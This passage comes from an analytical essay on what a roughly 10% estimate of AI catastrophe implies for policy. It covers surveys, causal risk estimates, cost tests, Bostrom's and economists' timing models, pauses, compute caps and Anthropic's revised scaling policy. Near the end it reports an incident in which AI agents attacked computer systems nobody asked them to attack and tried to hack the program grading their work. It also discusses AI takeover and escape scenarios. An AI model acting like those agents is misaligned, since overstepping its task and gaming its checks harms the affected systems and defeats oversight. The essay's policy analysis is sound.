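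*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) did add a condition to the main question, telling respondents to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". This is close to asking about the risk on current terms, although it leaves room for companies to restrain themselves. Before the event, a talk by Soares at Harvard in March 2026, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. The average was about 50%, compared with 16% for the AI researchers.

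The added condition may explain some of the difference, and Kestin and Soares say it may have pushed estimates up. But their 89 respondents had also chosen to spend an evening on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, picked from ranges rather than writing in a number, and answered more than two years later, after AI had advanced a good deal. Giving the condition to a random half of one sample would isolate the effect of the wording.

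Better evidence comes from asking the same people about two scenarios. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own. One scenario was business as usual, with no additional measures aimed at AI risks, and the other had governments and organisations making pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address these risks. Between the first scenario and the second, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 fell from about 17% to 9% for AI misalignment and from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities.

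These levels aren't comparable with Ord's, because Saeri and colleagues count as catastrophic anything on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, which is far short of extinction. The fall in risk between the two scenarios is more informative than the levels. On average the experts thought that ordinary, affordable measures would remove nearly half the risk, so an estimate from this group would mean little unless the reader knew which scenario it was for. The results don't show how much any particular measure contributes, because Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigations short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different packages. The two scenarios also don't yield an overall forecast, since that would require each expert to estimate how likely the mitigations are.

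### Whether advanced AI arrives, and when

Ord's one in ten also allows for the possibility that nobody builds AI more intelligent than humanity. He gave a 50% chance that people would build it within the century and a 20% chance of losing control of the future if they did, which multiply to 10%. Someone who accepts his 20% but has since become sure that such AI is coming should put the overall risk at 20%, even if they are no more pessimistic about controlling it.

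A lasting halt lowers the chance that anyone builds such a system, while safety investment lowers the chance of disaster if someone does. Halving either chance cuts Ord's estimate from 10% to 5%, so the estimate gives no reason to prefer one policy over the other.

Respondents don't always handle this condition consistently. Grace and colleagues also asked people to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, and then divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. This assumption should raise the estimated risk, since it excludes futures in which the technology never arrives. But the average for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, lower than the 16% for the main extinction question, which made no such assumption. The different question format may explain the lower figure. Either way, small differences between survey answers are a poor guide to how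 much the condition changes the risk.

The period can matter even more. Hubinger and Coxon gave estimates for the next ten years and Ord for the next hundred, while the main survey question had no time limit. If a 10% risk per decade continued for a century, the total would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. So Hubinger's estimate is much more alarming than Ord's unless nearly all the danger falls in the coming decade. Hubinger may think it does, if he expects AI to become either safely controlled or fatal by then. Survey respondents seem to have paid little attention to the period. Adding a hundred-year limit left the median at 5% and lowered the average only from 16.2% to 14.4%.

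Measuring risk over a fixed period can also make a policy look more effective than it is. If a pause delays a catastrophe from the ninth year to the twelfth, the ten-year risk falls even though the catastrophe still happens.

### Mistaking a forecast for a reason to relax

In the invented case with risks of 16% and 4%, a minister might hear that the risk is 10%, find that just about bearable and decide to do nothing. If her inaction means that no response comes, she has accepted a 16% risk rather than 10%, because her adviser's forecast averaged in some chance that she would act. That averaging is reasonable for an onlooker, but the minister is deciding whether to act, so she should compare 16% with 4%.

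A subtler mistake is to take comfort from a forecast that is low only because people will respond. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, came close to recommending this in June 2025. The podcaster Lex Fridman put his own probability of AI destroying civilisation at about 10% and asked for Pichai's. Pichai gave no number. According to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he argued that if the risk really is high, all of humanity will at some point unite to prevent it, and he called this a "self-modulating aspect". PPC Land's *Google CEO addresses AI doom scenarios with self modulating safety theory* (2025) quotes him as calling the underlying risk "actually pretty high". (The transcript prints that remark twice, and in the opening highlights the words "that doesn't mean I think" come before it. He went on to say that he *nevertheless* had faith in humanity, more or less,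 so a high underlying risk is probably what he meant.)

On that reading, Pichai thinks the current-terms risk is high and the all-in forecast is low. The position is coherent, but his confidence becomes less justified as more people share it. In the invented case, the risk is 16% if everyone hears "10%" and relaxes, because the response never comes, and 4% if the number frightens them into acting. A published forecast of 10% stays correct only if publishing it doesn't change the odds of a response. Ord noticed the same difficulty with estimates that depend on whether people take the estimator's advice.

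Ord also expected people to respond as the technology matured, after near misses and signs that nobody could ignore. But in the same interview he gave reasons to doubt that obvious danger is enough. Governments built nuclear arsenals knowing what they could do, and some planners saw the prospect of mutual destruction as an advantage. The evidence about AI may also stay ambiguous. If it does, some developers will put the risk at 50% and others at 2%, and those who say 2% will be the ones who go ahead.

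Ord's most encouraging precedent is the search for asteroids. Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids make impact craters, and proposed in 1980 that one had killed the dinosaurs. They then won support from both parties in the US Congress, and by 2020 astronomers had found about 95% of the estimated 920 asteroids between one and ten kilometres across that could threaten the Earth. But they were lucky that a comet crashed into Jupiter while the world watched, and that two Hollywood films about impacts came out. He wasn't very optimistic that the same thing would happen with other risks.

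Amodei rejects some people's picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice, with some fixed, random probability of disaster". He thinks people can change the size of the risk, and he now argues for slowing down for that reason. He believes the right choices can make the risk very small, but this leaves open how likely people are to make them. Someone could agree with all of this and still put the overall risk at 10%, or at 50%.

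### Estimates for particular policies

A few people have estimated the risk under different policies, which is closer to what premise 3 requires. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks five plans by how much political will they need. In Plan A, strong international cooperation gives the world about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled transition to very capable AI. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does the work with limited computing power. In Plan E, hardly anyone works on safety. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

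On these figures, a 10% all-in forecast would be far too optimistic. The forecast is again an average, this time over five plans. Even the best plan leaves a 7% risk, so a one in twenty chance of Plan E is enough to push the average above 10%. Greenblatt nevertheless recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. The policy with the lowest risk may not be the best one to work for if it is much less likely to happen.

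An earlier exchange on an AI safety forum shows how easily people lose track of these conditions. Critics claimed that many people in the field privately believe there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies unless progress towards human-level AI stops. One commenter objected that many of those people think policies short of a stop could bring the risk below 10%. Another pointed out that the claim was unclear, since "unless it stops" could mean stopping today or stopping at any point.

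The commenter's rough overall estimate in the exchange was 35%. It fell to 25% given an American executive order in 2024 pausing the scaling-up of AI, 5% given a good version of a regulatory agency that required safety arguments, and 3% given a full international pause of at least ten years that also covered hardware.

The commenter warned that the numbers also reflect what each event would reveal about the world. If countries manage to cooperate closely on a pause, other good things are probably happening too. And a *good version* of an agency, with political support behind it, already assumes some success. Subtracting the numbers gives a difference of 30 points for the agency and only ten for the executive order, but these differences don't isolate the effects of licensing and a national pause.

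Greenblatt's figures need the same caution, since he defines his plans partly by the political will available. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises later work on these scenarios, covers what a responsible frontier company should do in a Plan C world. Because the responsible company is part of that scenario, nobody could adopt Plan C in a world where the leading company was reckless, and a reckless company that copied the plan's steps would not achieve the same level of risk.

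Suppose that half of all possible worlds are careful, with cautious companies and governments that trust one another, and that the other half are careless. The risk is 4% in every careful world and 16% in every careless one, whether or not there is a pause. Suppose also that all the careful worlds pause and none of the careless ones do. The risk given a pause is then 4%, the risk without one is 16%, and the all-in forecast is 10%, as before, but this time the pause has no effect on the risk.

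Researchers who study causation write P(*C* | do(*R*)) for the risk if somebody brings about *R* and leaves everything else as it was. The risk reduction from a policy is P(*C* | do(not *R*)) − P(*C* | do(*R*)). Replacing "do" with "given" can produce a very different number, because the adoption of a policy is itself evidence about the risk. The search for asteroids, for example, lowered the estimated risk of an impact without moving any asteroids. In an average century, the chance that an asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth is about one in 1.5 million. Ord puts it at about a hundredth of that for the next century, because astronomers have plotted the paths of the big ones and found none on course to hit the Earth.

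Comparing the risk with and without a pause could make pausing look more or less effective than it is. Suppose governments pause AI development after a clear warning, such as an AI system that nearly escapes human control. The warning itself would probably make companies more careful and bring more people into safety work, and an estimator who credits the pause with those effects will overrate it. But the near escape would also show that AI systems are more dangerous than people had hoped. If pauses happen mainly in worlds where AI is more dangerous, the risk given a pause will look high even if pausing helps a great deal, just as people undergoing chemotherapy die of cancer more often than people who aren't.

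An estimator can get closer to a policy's causal effect on the risk by imagining a decision that almost went the other way. If a legislature passes a licensing law by one vote, the warnings, the companies and the public mood just before the count would have been the same had the law failed, so almost any difference in risk between the two outcomes is due to the law. This method is harder to apply to Greenblatt's Plan A, because no single vote separates the present from ten years of international cooperation.

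## How much a policy must lower the risk to be worth its cost

Someone who has estimated how much a policy would lower the risk still has to compare that with what the policy costs. The policy passes the cost test if

risk reduction × value at stake > cost

The value at stake is how much would be lost in a catastrophe. The cost includes money, forgone benefits and any other danger the policy creates, such as a more oppressive government. (If the policy itself makes an AI catastrophe more likely in some way, that already counts as a smaller risk reduction, and nobody should count it twice.)

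If we divide a policy's cost and benefit by the value at stake, we can measure both in percentage points of catastrophe risk. A policy costs two points for a given person if she considers its other costs just as bad as a two-point rise in the chance of catastrophe.

The level of risk only limits how much a policy can achieve, since no policy can remove more risk than there is. If the risk on current terms is 10%, a policy that costs the equivalent of more than ten percentage points of risk fails the test. Below that limit, the result depends on how much the policy lowers the risk. Spending money to reduce a 10% risk isn't justified if nobody can reduce it, but a cheap inspection that would cut a 3% risk to 1% is probably worth its cost.

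Within the cap, policies should be compared by tractability, such as the percentage points of risk they remove per billion dollars or per year of delay. Tractability usually falls as people do more, because they try the most promising projects first. A government that has already paused for two years should therefore estimate how much a third year would lower the risk, and the average reduction over the first two may be a poor guide.

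### Three policies and a pause that fails

The following numbers are invented. The risk starts at 10%, and a government can choose among a pause, a licensing law and a programme of safety investment.

| Policy | Risk afterwards | Risk reduction | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause that holds | 6% | 4 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| Licensing | 8% | 2 points | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
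| Safety investment | 8.5% | 1.5 points | 0.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Pause that holds half the time | 9% on average | 1 point | 2 points | −1 point |

If the government can adopt only one policy and is sure a pause would hold, it should pause. Safety investment is much better value, though, since it removes 15 points of risk per point of cost, compared with four for licensing and two for the pause. This matters if the government can combine policies. Suppose each one removes the same proportion of whatever risk the others leave. Licensing and safety investment together then bring the risk down to 6.8% at a cost of 0.6 points, a net gain of 2.6, which beats the pause alone. Adding the pause to them would gain only another 0.7 points. (The real effects would probably overlap more than this, because a licensing body might demand the same safety work that the investment pays for.)

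The last row of the table accounts for the chance that a pause might fail, for example because some country cheats. Suppose the pause holds only half the time, and the risk rises to 12% when it doesn't. The average of 6% and 12% is 9%, so the pause removes one percentage point of risk but still costs the equivalent of two. That makes it the worst of the three policies instead of the best, although the ten percent judgment hasn't changed. The pause has to hold two thirds of the time to break even, and about 92% of the time to do better than licensing.

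None of these policies would satisfy someone with a tolerability limit of 1%, since even all three together leave a risk of about 4%. She could still use the test to rank the options, but she would have to keep looking for a better one or argue that the circumstances are exceptional.

### What a year of delay costs

The two-point figure for the pause's harm was made up, and much of the disagreement about real pauses is over how large that harm would be. The largest part is usually the deaths that AI could have prevented. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If AI would have prevented all those deaths, delaying it by a year would lose as many lives among people now living as raising the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points.

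A calculation like this seems to lie behind a rule from online debates about AI, that development should be slowed by a year only if doing so removes at least one percentage point of extinction risk. The threshold is high because it is based on the assumption that AI would more or less abolish death as soon as it arrived. If AI would instead have given each person who dies during the delay another ten years of life, and extinction would take forty years from the average person, the required reduction falls to about 0.2 points. It falls much further for anyone who cares about future generations, since extinction would prevent them from ever living, while a year's delay would not.

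For someone who puts the risk on current terms at 10%, the rule allows at most ten years of delay, and only if the delay removes the whole risk. The rule also applies to each additional year. In one exchange, a participant guessed that a one-year pause around the time human-level AI arrives would bring about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. If that is right, and ten years would remove six percentage points of risk, the first year removes three and the other nine average a third of a point each. The first year is then well above the one point per year that the rule requires, while most of the later years fall below it.

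The same participant thought that a one-year pause would lower the risk by at least ten percentage points. The other put the whole risk at not much more than 10% and so doubted that any policy could lower it that much, but agreed that a one-year pause might plausibly meet a threshold of 0.7 points. Both accepted roughly the same estimate of what would be lost through delay, but they disagreed about how much of the risk a pause would remove.

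Greenblatt argues that, on his much higher estimates of the risk, even the one-point rule would probably justify waiting about ten years before building AI far beyond human ability. During that time people could use AI systems at or somewhat below the level of top human experts, under close control, and those systems might do a good deal to reduce ongoing deaths. Greenblatt sees only about a 7% chance that the world will respond on anything like the scale the rule would justify. So whether someone accepts the rule or also counts future people makes little difference to the steps he most wants now. He concedes that it would make a difference to the very long pauses some campaigners discuss.

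His suggestion also shows that the harm a delay does depends on which research it stops. Halting all AI research would give up whatever medical progress that research would have brought, but a halt on only the most capable systems might keep much of it.

Critics of the rule object that accepting a 1% risk of extinction every year in exchange for faster progress would probably cause extinction within a century, and the chance would indeed be about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). But the objection applies only if people face the choice repeatedly. If the transition to superintelligence happens once, people accept its risk once, and what they do afterwards is a separate decision.

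Other dangers also continue during a delay, and AI might have helped with them. Ord puts the risk from all causes at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten, which leaves about seven percentage points a century, or 0.07 a year, for pandemics, nuclear war and everything else. So even if AI would have removed all these other dangers immediately, the harm from leaving them in place during a delay is about a tenth of the harm from deaths, measured by the rule's own method.

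### Bostrom's heart patient

Bostrom asks whether it would be "wildly irresponsible" to expose humanity to a one in ten chance of annihilation. He answers that AI is more like risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, because without AI everyone alive will die, most within a few decades.

His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine holds everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching superintelligence with a risk *x* of disaster raises life expectancy if

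(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. For it to hold at a 10% risk, AI would need to add only about four and a half years.

That model compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety work lowers the risk, although some people die in the meantime. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and *k* the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. The best policy is to wait until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*k* + *m*₀), or to launch at once if it is already lower. If the risk halves every year, for example, *k* is about 0.69 and the model's best policy is to launch when the risk reaches 3.4%.

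*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives results for starting risks of 5% and 20% but not 10%. The middle column below comes from applying the same model to a 10% risk.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Start at 5% | Start at 10% | Start at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 8 months |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 1.6 years | Wait 2.6 years |
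| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1 year | Wait 1.3 years |

The top row has no delay because waiting lowers the risk so little, and the bottom row has only a short delay because the safety work is soon done. In this model, a 10% risk justifies some delay only if safety work removes at least about a fifth of the remaining risk each year.

The second row depends heavily on a simplification. Bostrom gives everyone the same constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, because that matches an average of 40 years left. In fact only about 0.75% of people die in a given year, because most people now alive will die decades from now. With a starting risk of 10%, the first year of delay has to lower the risk by about 2.2 percentage points under the constant rate, but only about 0.6 under the actual one. Safety work that removes a tenth of the risk each year would lower it by one point in the first year, which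 is too little under the constant rate but enough under the actual one. The recommendation therefore changes from launching at once to waiting, at least for a while.

Bostrom's more elaborate model lets the rate of safety progress change. He expects researchers to learn fastest just after they have a system capable of full deployment, because they can then test that system and use it to help with safety research. In eight scenarios with a starting risk of 5% or 20%, the best pause at that stage is at most about 1.3 years. He therefore advises reaching that stage quickly and then deploying slowly, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, a pause before anyone has such a system uses up time that would be more valuable later.

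The best pause is longer if mortality falls without superintelligence. If mortality fell to its post-superintelligence level before deployment, and people discounted the future at 1.5% a year, he finds that the best delay would be up to about six years at a 20% starting risk. The length of the pause therefore depends on how likely such medical progress is without superintelligence, which he does not estimate.

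Most of the criticism, however, concerns Bostrom's deliberate choice to count only the interests of people now alive. In the discussion published with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he wouldn't argue this standpoint is right all things considered, but that it may be part of a better view. One reader objected there that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have bet humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom also denies that his models support any particular policy by themselves, since nobody controls the timing and a badly designed pause could do harm.

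Counting future generations can make it best to wait much longer before launching superintelligence. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the one-off danger of launching against the danger that something else destroys humanity first. In Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional yearly gain in safety has fallen to the yearly risk from everything else. Suppose that other risk is 0.07% a year, as Ord's estimates suggest, and AI risk starts at 10%, with safety work removing a tenth of what remains each year. Humanity should then wait about 26 years, until the AI risk is below 1%. In Bostrom's own model, the same starting risk and rate of progress make it best to launch at once.

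Binder found it surprisingly easy to construct cases in which a risk of a few percent is a rational gamble for humanity. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept even larger risks. Binder therefore warns that better safety techniques might persuade such people to launch AI sooner, so spreading the techniques may not always reduce the risk.

### How much extra wealth is worth

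Economists have also asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In "The AI Dilemma" (2024), Charles Jones considers a planner who decides how long to run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom reports that the best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

Suppose each year of AI permanently raises consumption by 8% and carries a 1% risk of extinction, and that the economy doesn't grow without AI. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than eight times a year's consumption. If a year of life starts out worth four times a year's consumption, the risk is worth taking at first. But the value of a year of life relative to consumption rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them while being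 alive matters as much as ever.

How fast the ratio rises depends on a parameter economists call relative risk aversion, written θ. If θ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to her wellbeing however rich she already is. The ratio then reaches eight only after consumption has grown about 55-fold, so the planner runs AI for 50 years and accepts a total extinction risk of 39%. If θ is 2, the ratio reaches eight when consumption has grown by only 80%, so the planner stops after about seven years and accepts a risk of about 7%.

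Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study a planner who must choose between two futures. In one, AI never takes over and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over and either kills everyone immediately or, if it shares human goals, brings much faster growth. The wellbeing that people get from consumption *C* is

u(*C*) = (*C*^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where *C* is a multiple of the minimum that keeps a person alive. With growth of 30% after a successful takeover and wellbeing discounted at 3% a year, the largest risk of immediate extinction that the planner accepts is as follows.

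| Relative risk aversion (θ) | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (baseline) | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

A 10% risk is about 36 times the limit at the baseline, but well within it at θ = 1. Growiec and Prettner agree with Jones that the difference depends on whether wellbeing has a ceiling. When θ is 1 or less, wellbeing can grow forever, so a rich enough future can compensate for a large chance of having no future. When θ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, which is 2 at θ = 1.5. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most estimates of individual risk aversion are in that range, but they warn that nobody knows whether such estimates apply to how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

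The acceptable risk also depends on how close people already are to the greatest possible wellbeing. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the survival minimum, which would be roughly right for an American if it were possible to live on a dollar a year. At θ = 1.5, that much consumption already gives people 99.5% of the greatest possible wellbeing. However rich AI made them, it could add less than half a percent, and a planner shouldn't risk much for that. If present consumption were only 40 times the minimum, the same calculation would allow a risk of about 10%. The very low baseline limit therefore comes from the starting level of consumption as well as from θ.

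The discount rate also has a large effect. In the baseline, the planner would accept AI that is certain to kill everyone, as long as it does so at least 196 years after taking over. At 3% a year, wellbeing that far away counts for about 0.28% as much as wellbeing today, so the planner treats certain extinction then as about as bad as a 0.28% chance of extinction now. Presumably, few people who call a ten percent risk unacceptable would accept that.

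Bostrom's limit of 97% is far above this baseline limit of 0.28% partly because Bostrom's patients gain centuries of life, whereas Growiec and Prettner's planner gains consumption. When Bostrom allows for extra years becoming less valuable as life gets longer, he uses the same kind of formula with a parameter of 0.26, a typical figure from health economics, instead of 1.5. Jones also found that the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates. Someone who thinks AI will mainly make already comfortable people richer should therefore be far more cautious than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

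Growiec and Prettner also calculate what removing the risk would be worth. Even at θ = 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to get rid of a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They infer that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That conclusion needs a premise about tractability, because a planner who would pay almost anything to eliminate the risk should still pay nothing for work that doesn't reduce it. It would take only a little tractability to justify more than the tiny share of the world's output that now goes to such work, but the calculation can't tell a government how much more. (Jones has studied how much to spend once that premise is explicit.)

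### If the danger never goes away

In "High Risk, Low Reward" (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that, for people whose main concern is humanity's long future, a higher risk does not necessarily make reducing it more valuable. If the danger is high now and stays high, humanity will probably die out in a later century even if it survives this one, so reducing the risk now protects less of that future.

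In his simplest model, humanity faces the same risk *r* in every century, and each century it survives has value *v*. The expected value of getting through the present century, counting everything that follows, is then *v*/*r*. A policy that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so its value is

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

Removing all of this century's risk is worth one extra century on average, whether the risk is 1% or 10% per century. Each percentage point removed is therefore worth a century if the risk is 1%, but only a tenth of a century if it is 10%.

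The usual reply is that the danger may be temporary. Suppose the risk is 10% this century and 0.1% in every later one. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect to last about 1,000 more, so removing the 10% risk is worth about 100 centuries, a hundred times what it was worth in Thorstad's model. Bostrom mentions an argument of this kind by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggested in 2020 that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection.

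The reply works only if the risk falls a long way and fairly soon, and Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown it will. AI risk might fall this way if people learn to build superintelligence that reliably does what they intend, because it could then protect them from later dangers, including other AI systems. But they might have to solve the problem again for each new generation of systems. Growiec and Prettner find that their baseline planner would never choose AI if the danger keeps growing with consumption.

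Thorstad's argument doesn't apply to the interests of people now alive. A 10% risk of extinction means 800 million expected deaths among them, and that alone could justify an expensive policy.

It also applies only to policies whose effect ends with the century. In the same model with a 10% risk, a policy that lowered the risk to 9% in this century and every later one would add about 1.1 centuries on average, slightly more than removing all of this century's risk. So if the danger is permanent, a lasting licensing body that lowers the risk modestly could be worth more than a temporary pause that works perfectly.

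## Whether a pause lowers the risk, postpones it or moves it elsewhere

A pause doesn't by itself make AI safer. Judging a ten percent risk of catastrophe unacceptable justifies a pause only if people will use the extra time to make later AI safer, nobody else will build what the pausing developers have stopped building, somebody can enforce the halt, and the halt can end without bringing the danger straight back. If people waste the time, the pause only postpones the risk, and if rivals carry on, it moves the risk to developers who may be less careful.

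### Risk per month and risk per step

Some of the danger from AI builds up with time. Every month that today's models are in use, criminals may find a way to attack people with them, or spies may steal them. The rest comes each time a developer trains a system more capable than any before it and finds out whether people can control it. A developer who trains that system in September instead of March runs the same risk, unless somebody has learned how to reduce it in between.

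Suppose, with invented numbers, that five steps separate today's models from superintelligence. Each step carries a 1.8% chance of catastrophe, and each month on the way adds 0.05%. If the journey takes *T* months, the total risk is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^*T* × (1 − 0.018)^5

| | Months | Risk per step | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present speed | 30 | 1.8% | 10.0% |
| Half speed, nobody learns anything | 60 | 1.8% | 11.4% |
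| Half speed, each step a third safer | 60 | 1.2% | 8.6% |

Halving the pace leaves the total risk unchanged if the extra time lowers the risk per step by about a sixth, to 1.5%. A complete halt involves the same trade-off, since a year's halt adds about 0.6 percentage points of the risk that accumulates monthly and leaves all five steps still to come. If most of the risk accumulated monthly, and a well-controlled superintelligence would end it, hurrying would be safer than slowing down. But people who put the risk at around ten percent mostly worry about systems that don't exist yet, so they presumably think most of it comes from the steps.

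In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) uses the analogy of someone driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that she can't see her hand. Slowing to 50 won't save her, because she will still reach the edge, so he concludes that she must stop the car. Stopping keeps her safe for as long as she stays put, but if she means to drive on one day, she also needs the fog to lift.

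Whether a pause lowers the risk or only postpones it matters for how a government writes a limit. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that regulators might eventually hold each company to less than, say, 1% existential risk per month. A company could stay just under that limit every month and still pass 10% in total within eleven months, so a monthly limit would need to be paired with a limit on total risk.

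### What people would do with the time

Amodei thought the pause that campaigners asked for in 2023 failed at this first premise, because the models of the day couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to any significant degree. He thought slowing down to study their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes right and wrong. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

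Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI has advanced much faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet.

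A rough estimate of "greatly reduce" is enough here. If the risk on current terms is 10% and two years of alignment work would halve it, each year removes an average of 2.5 percentage points. That is well above the one point per year that tends to satisfy even people who give the most weight to the benefits lost through delay.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo leads, doubts that two years is enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. He doesn't think researchers are just a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even with AI systems helping them. Jakub Pachocki worries that safety researchers need more powerful models to work on, which is a reason against a long pause. If he is right,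 researchers will at some stage have learned most of what they can from existing models, and further waiting will yield little. Nobody knows when that would be, though it largely determines how long a pause could remain useful.

A pause also doesn't by itself make a company spend the time on safety. In one illustrative breakdown, by Lifland's colleagues Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, a developer uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 4% for all other research, including safety. A pause would free the 64%, and the company might well use it to serve more customers. One option in the plan by Lifland and colleagues would require companies to use at least 25% of their computing power for safety work and, with few exceptions, to publish all the code and results. It requires publication because auditors can't easily tell safety research from capabilities research, and a company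 that has to show its rivals everything has little reason to disguise one as the other.

### How much time the current proposals would buy

The AI Futures Project has estimated how long several measures would delay the most dangerous stage of AI development. Its figures are all medians or rough estimates with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Companies may use at most 15% of their computing power for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year |
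| A new frontier model may not help to build its successors for 60 to 90 days | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, 3.5 to 5 months until it can automate nearly all white-collar work |
| The same, for 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| One developer postpones one training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days |

Amodei proposed the waiting period of 60 to 90 days as law in a November 2026 sequel to his essay, and would let a government agency lengthen it. Anthropic is voluntarily adopting the 14-day version as an experiment. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called that delay very substantial, given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

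The six-week delay may be substantial commercially, but it does little to postpone dangerous AI because Anthropic's other research continued during that time. Lifland suspects that his model slightly underestimates the effect. The waiting period does more because it slows the feedback from every model to the next. However, the estimate for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

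Häggström made his own estimate of the delay from the 14-day wait. If six more generations of models remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, the wait adds 6 × 14 = 84 days. He meant this as an optimistic figure, since it assumes that no progress happens while everyone waits. It is three to six times the delay that the AI Futures Project expects, although the two estimates use different end points.

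So Amodei's own measures would deliver less than he thinks a pause in all but name could. He wants a year or two, and the waiting period adds two to five months. Letting governments block unsafe models, which he also wants, could add a good deal more, depending on how strict they are. Of the measures in the table, only the cap on computing power reaches a year. Larsen and Dean, who propose the cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

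### If one company stops

From September 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pausing if its models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February without that commitment.

The main reason concerned the second premise, that others won't fill the gap. The overall risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added that it repeatedly could not show whether its models had crossed a danger threshold, that American politics had turned towards competition and growth, and that no company could meet the strictest safeguards alone. The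 think tank RAND, for instance, considers its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead and good evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The other is when every competitor near the frontier can make a strong case that its own risks are contained, and Anthropic can't yet do the same. Neither seems likely soon. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, by the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026), expects the company to have a lead of less than a month.

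How much Anthropic gave up is in dispute. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was racing ahead without equivalent ones. They had thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger the pause. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't have kept. But they worry that other companies will now weaken their own commitments, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable will alarm nobody if the company releases the model anyway. They add that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

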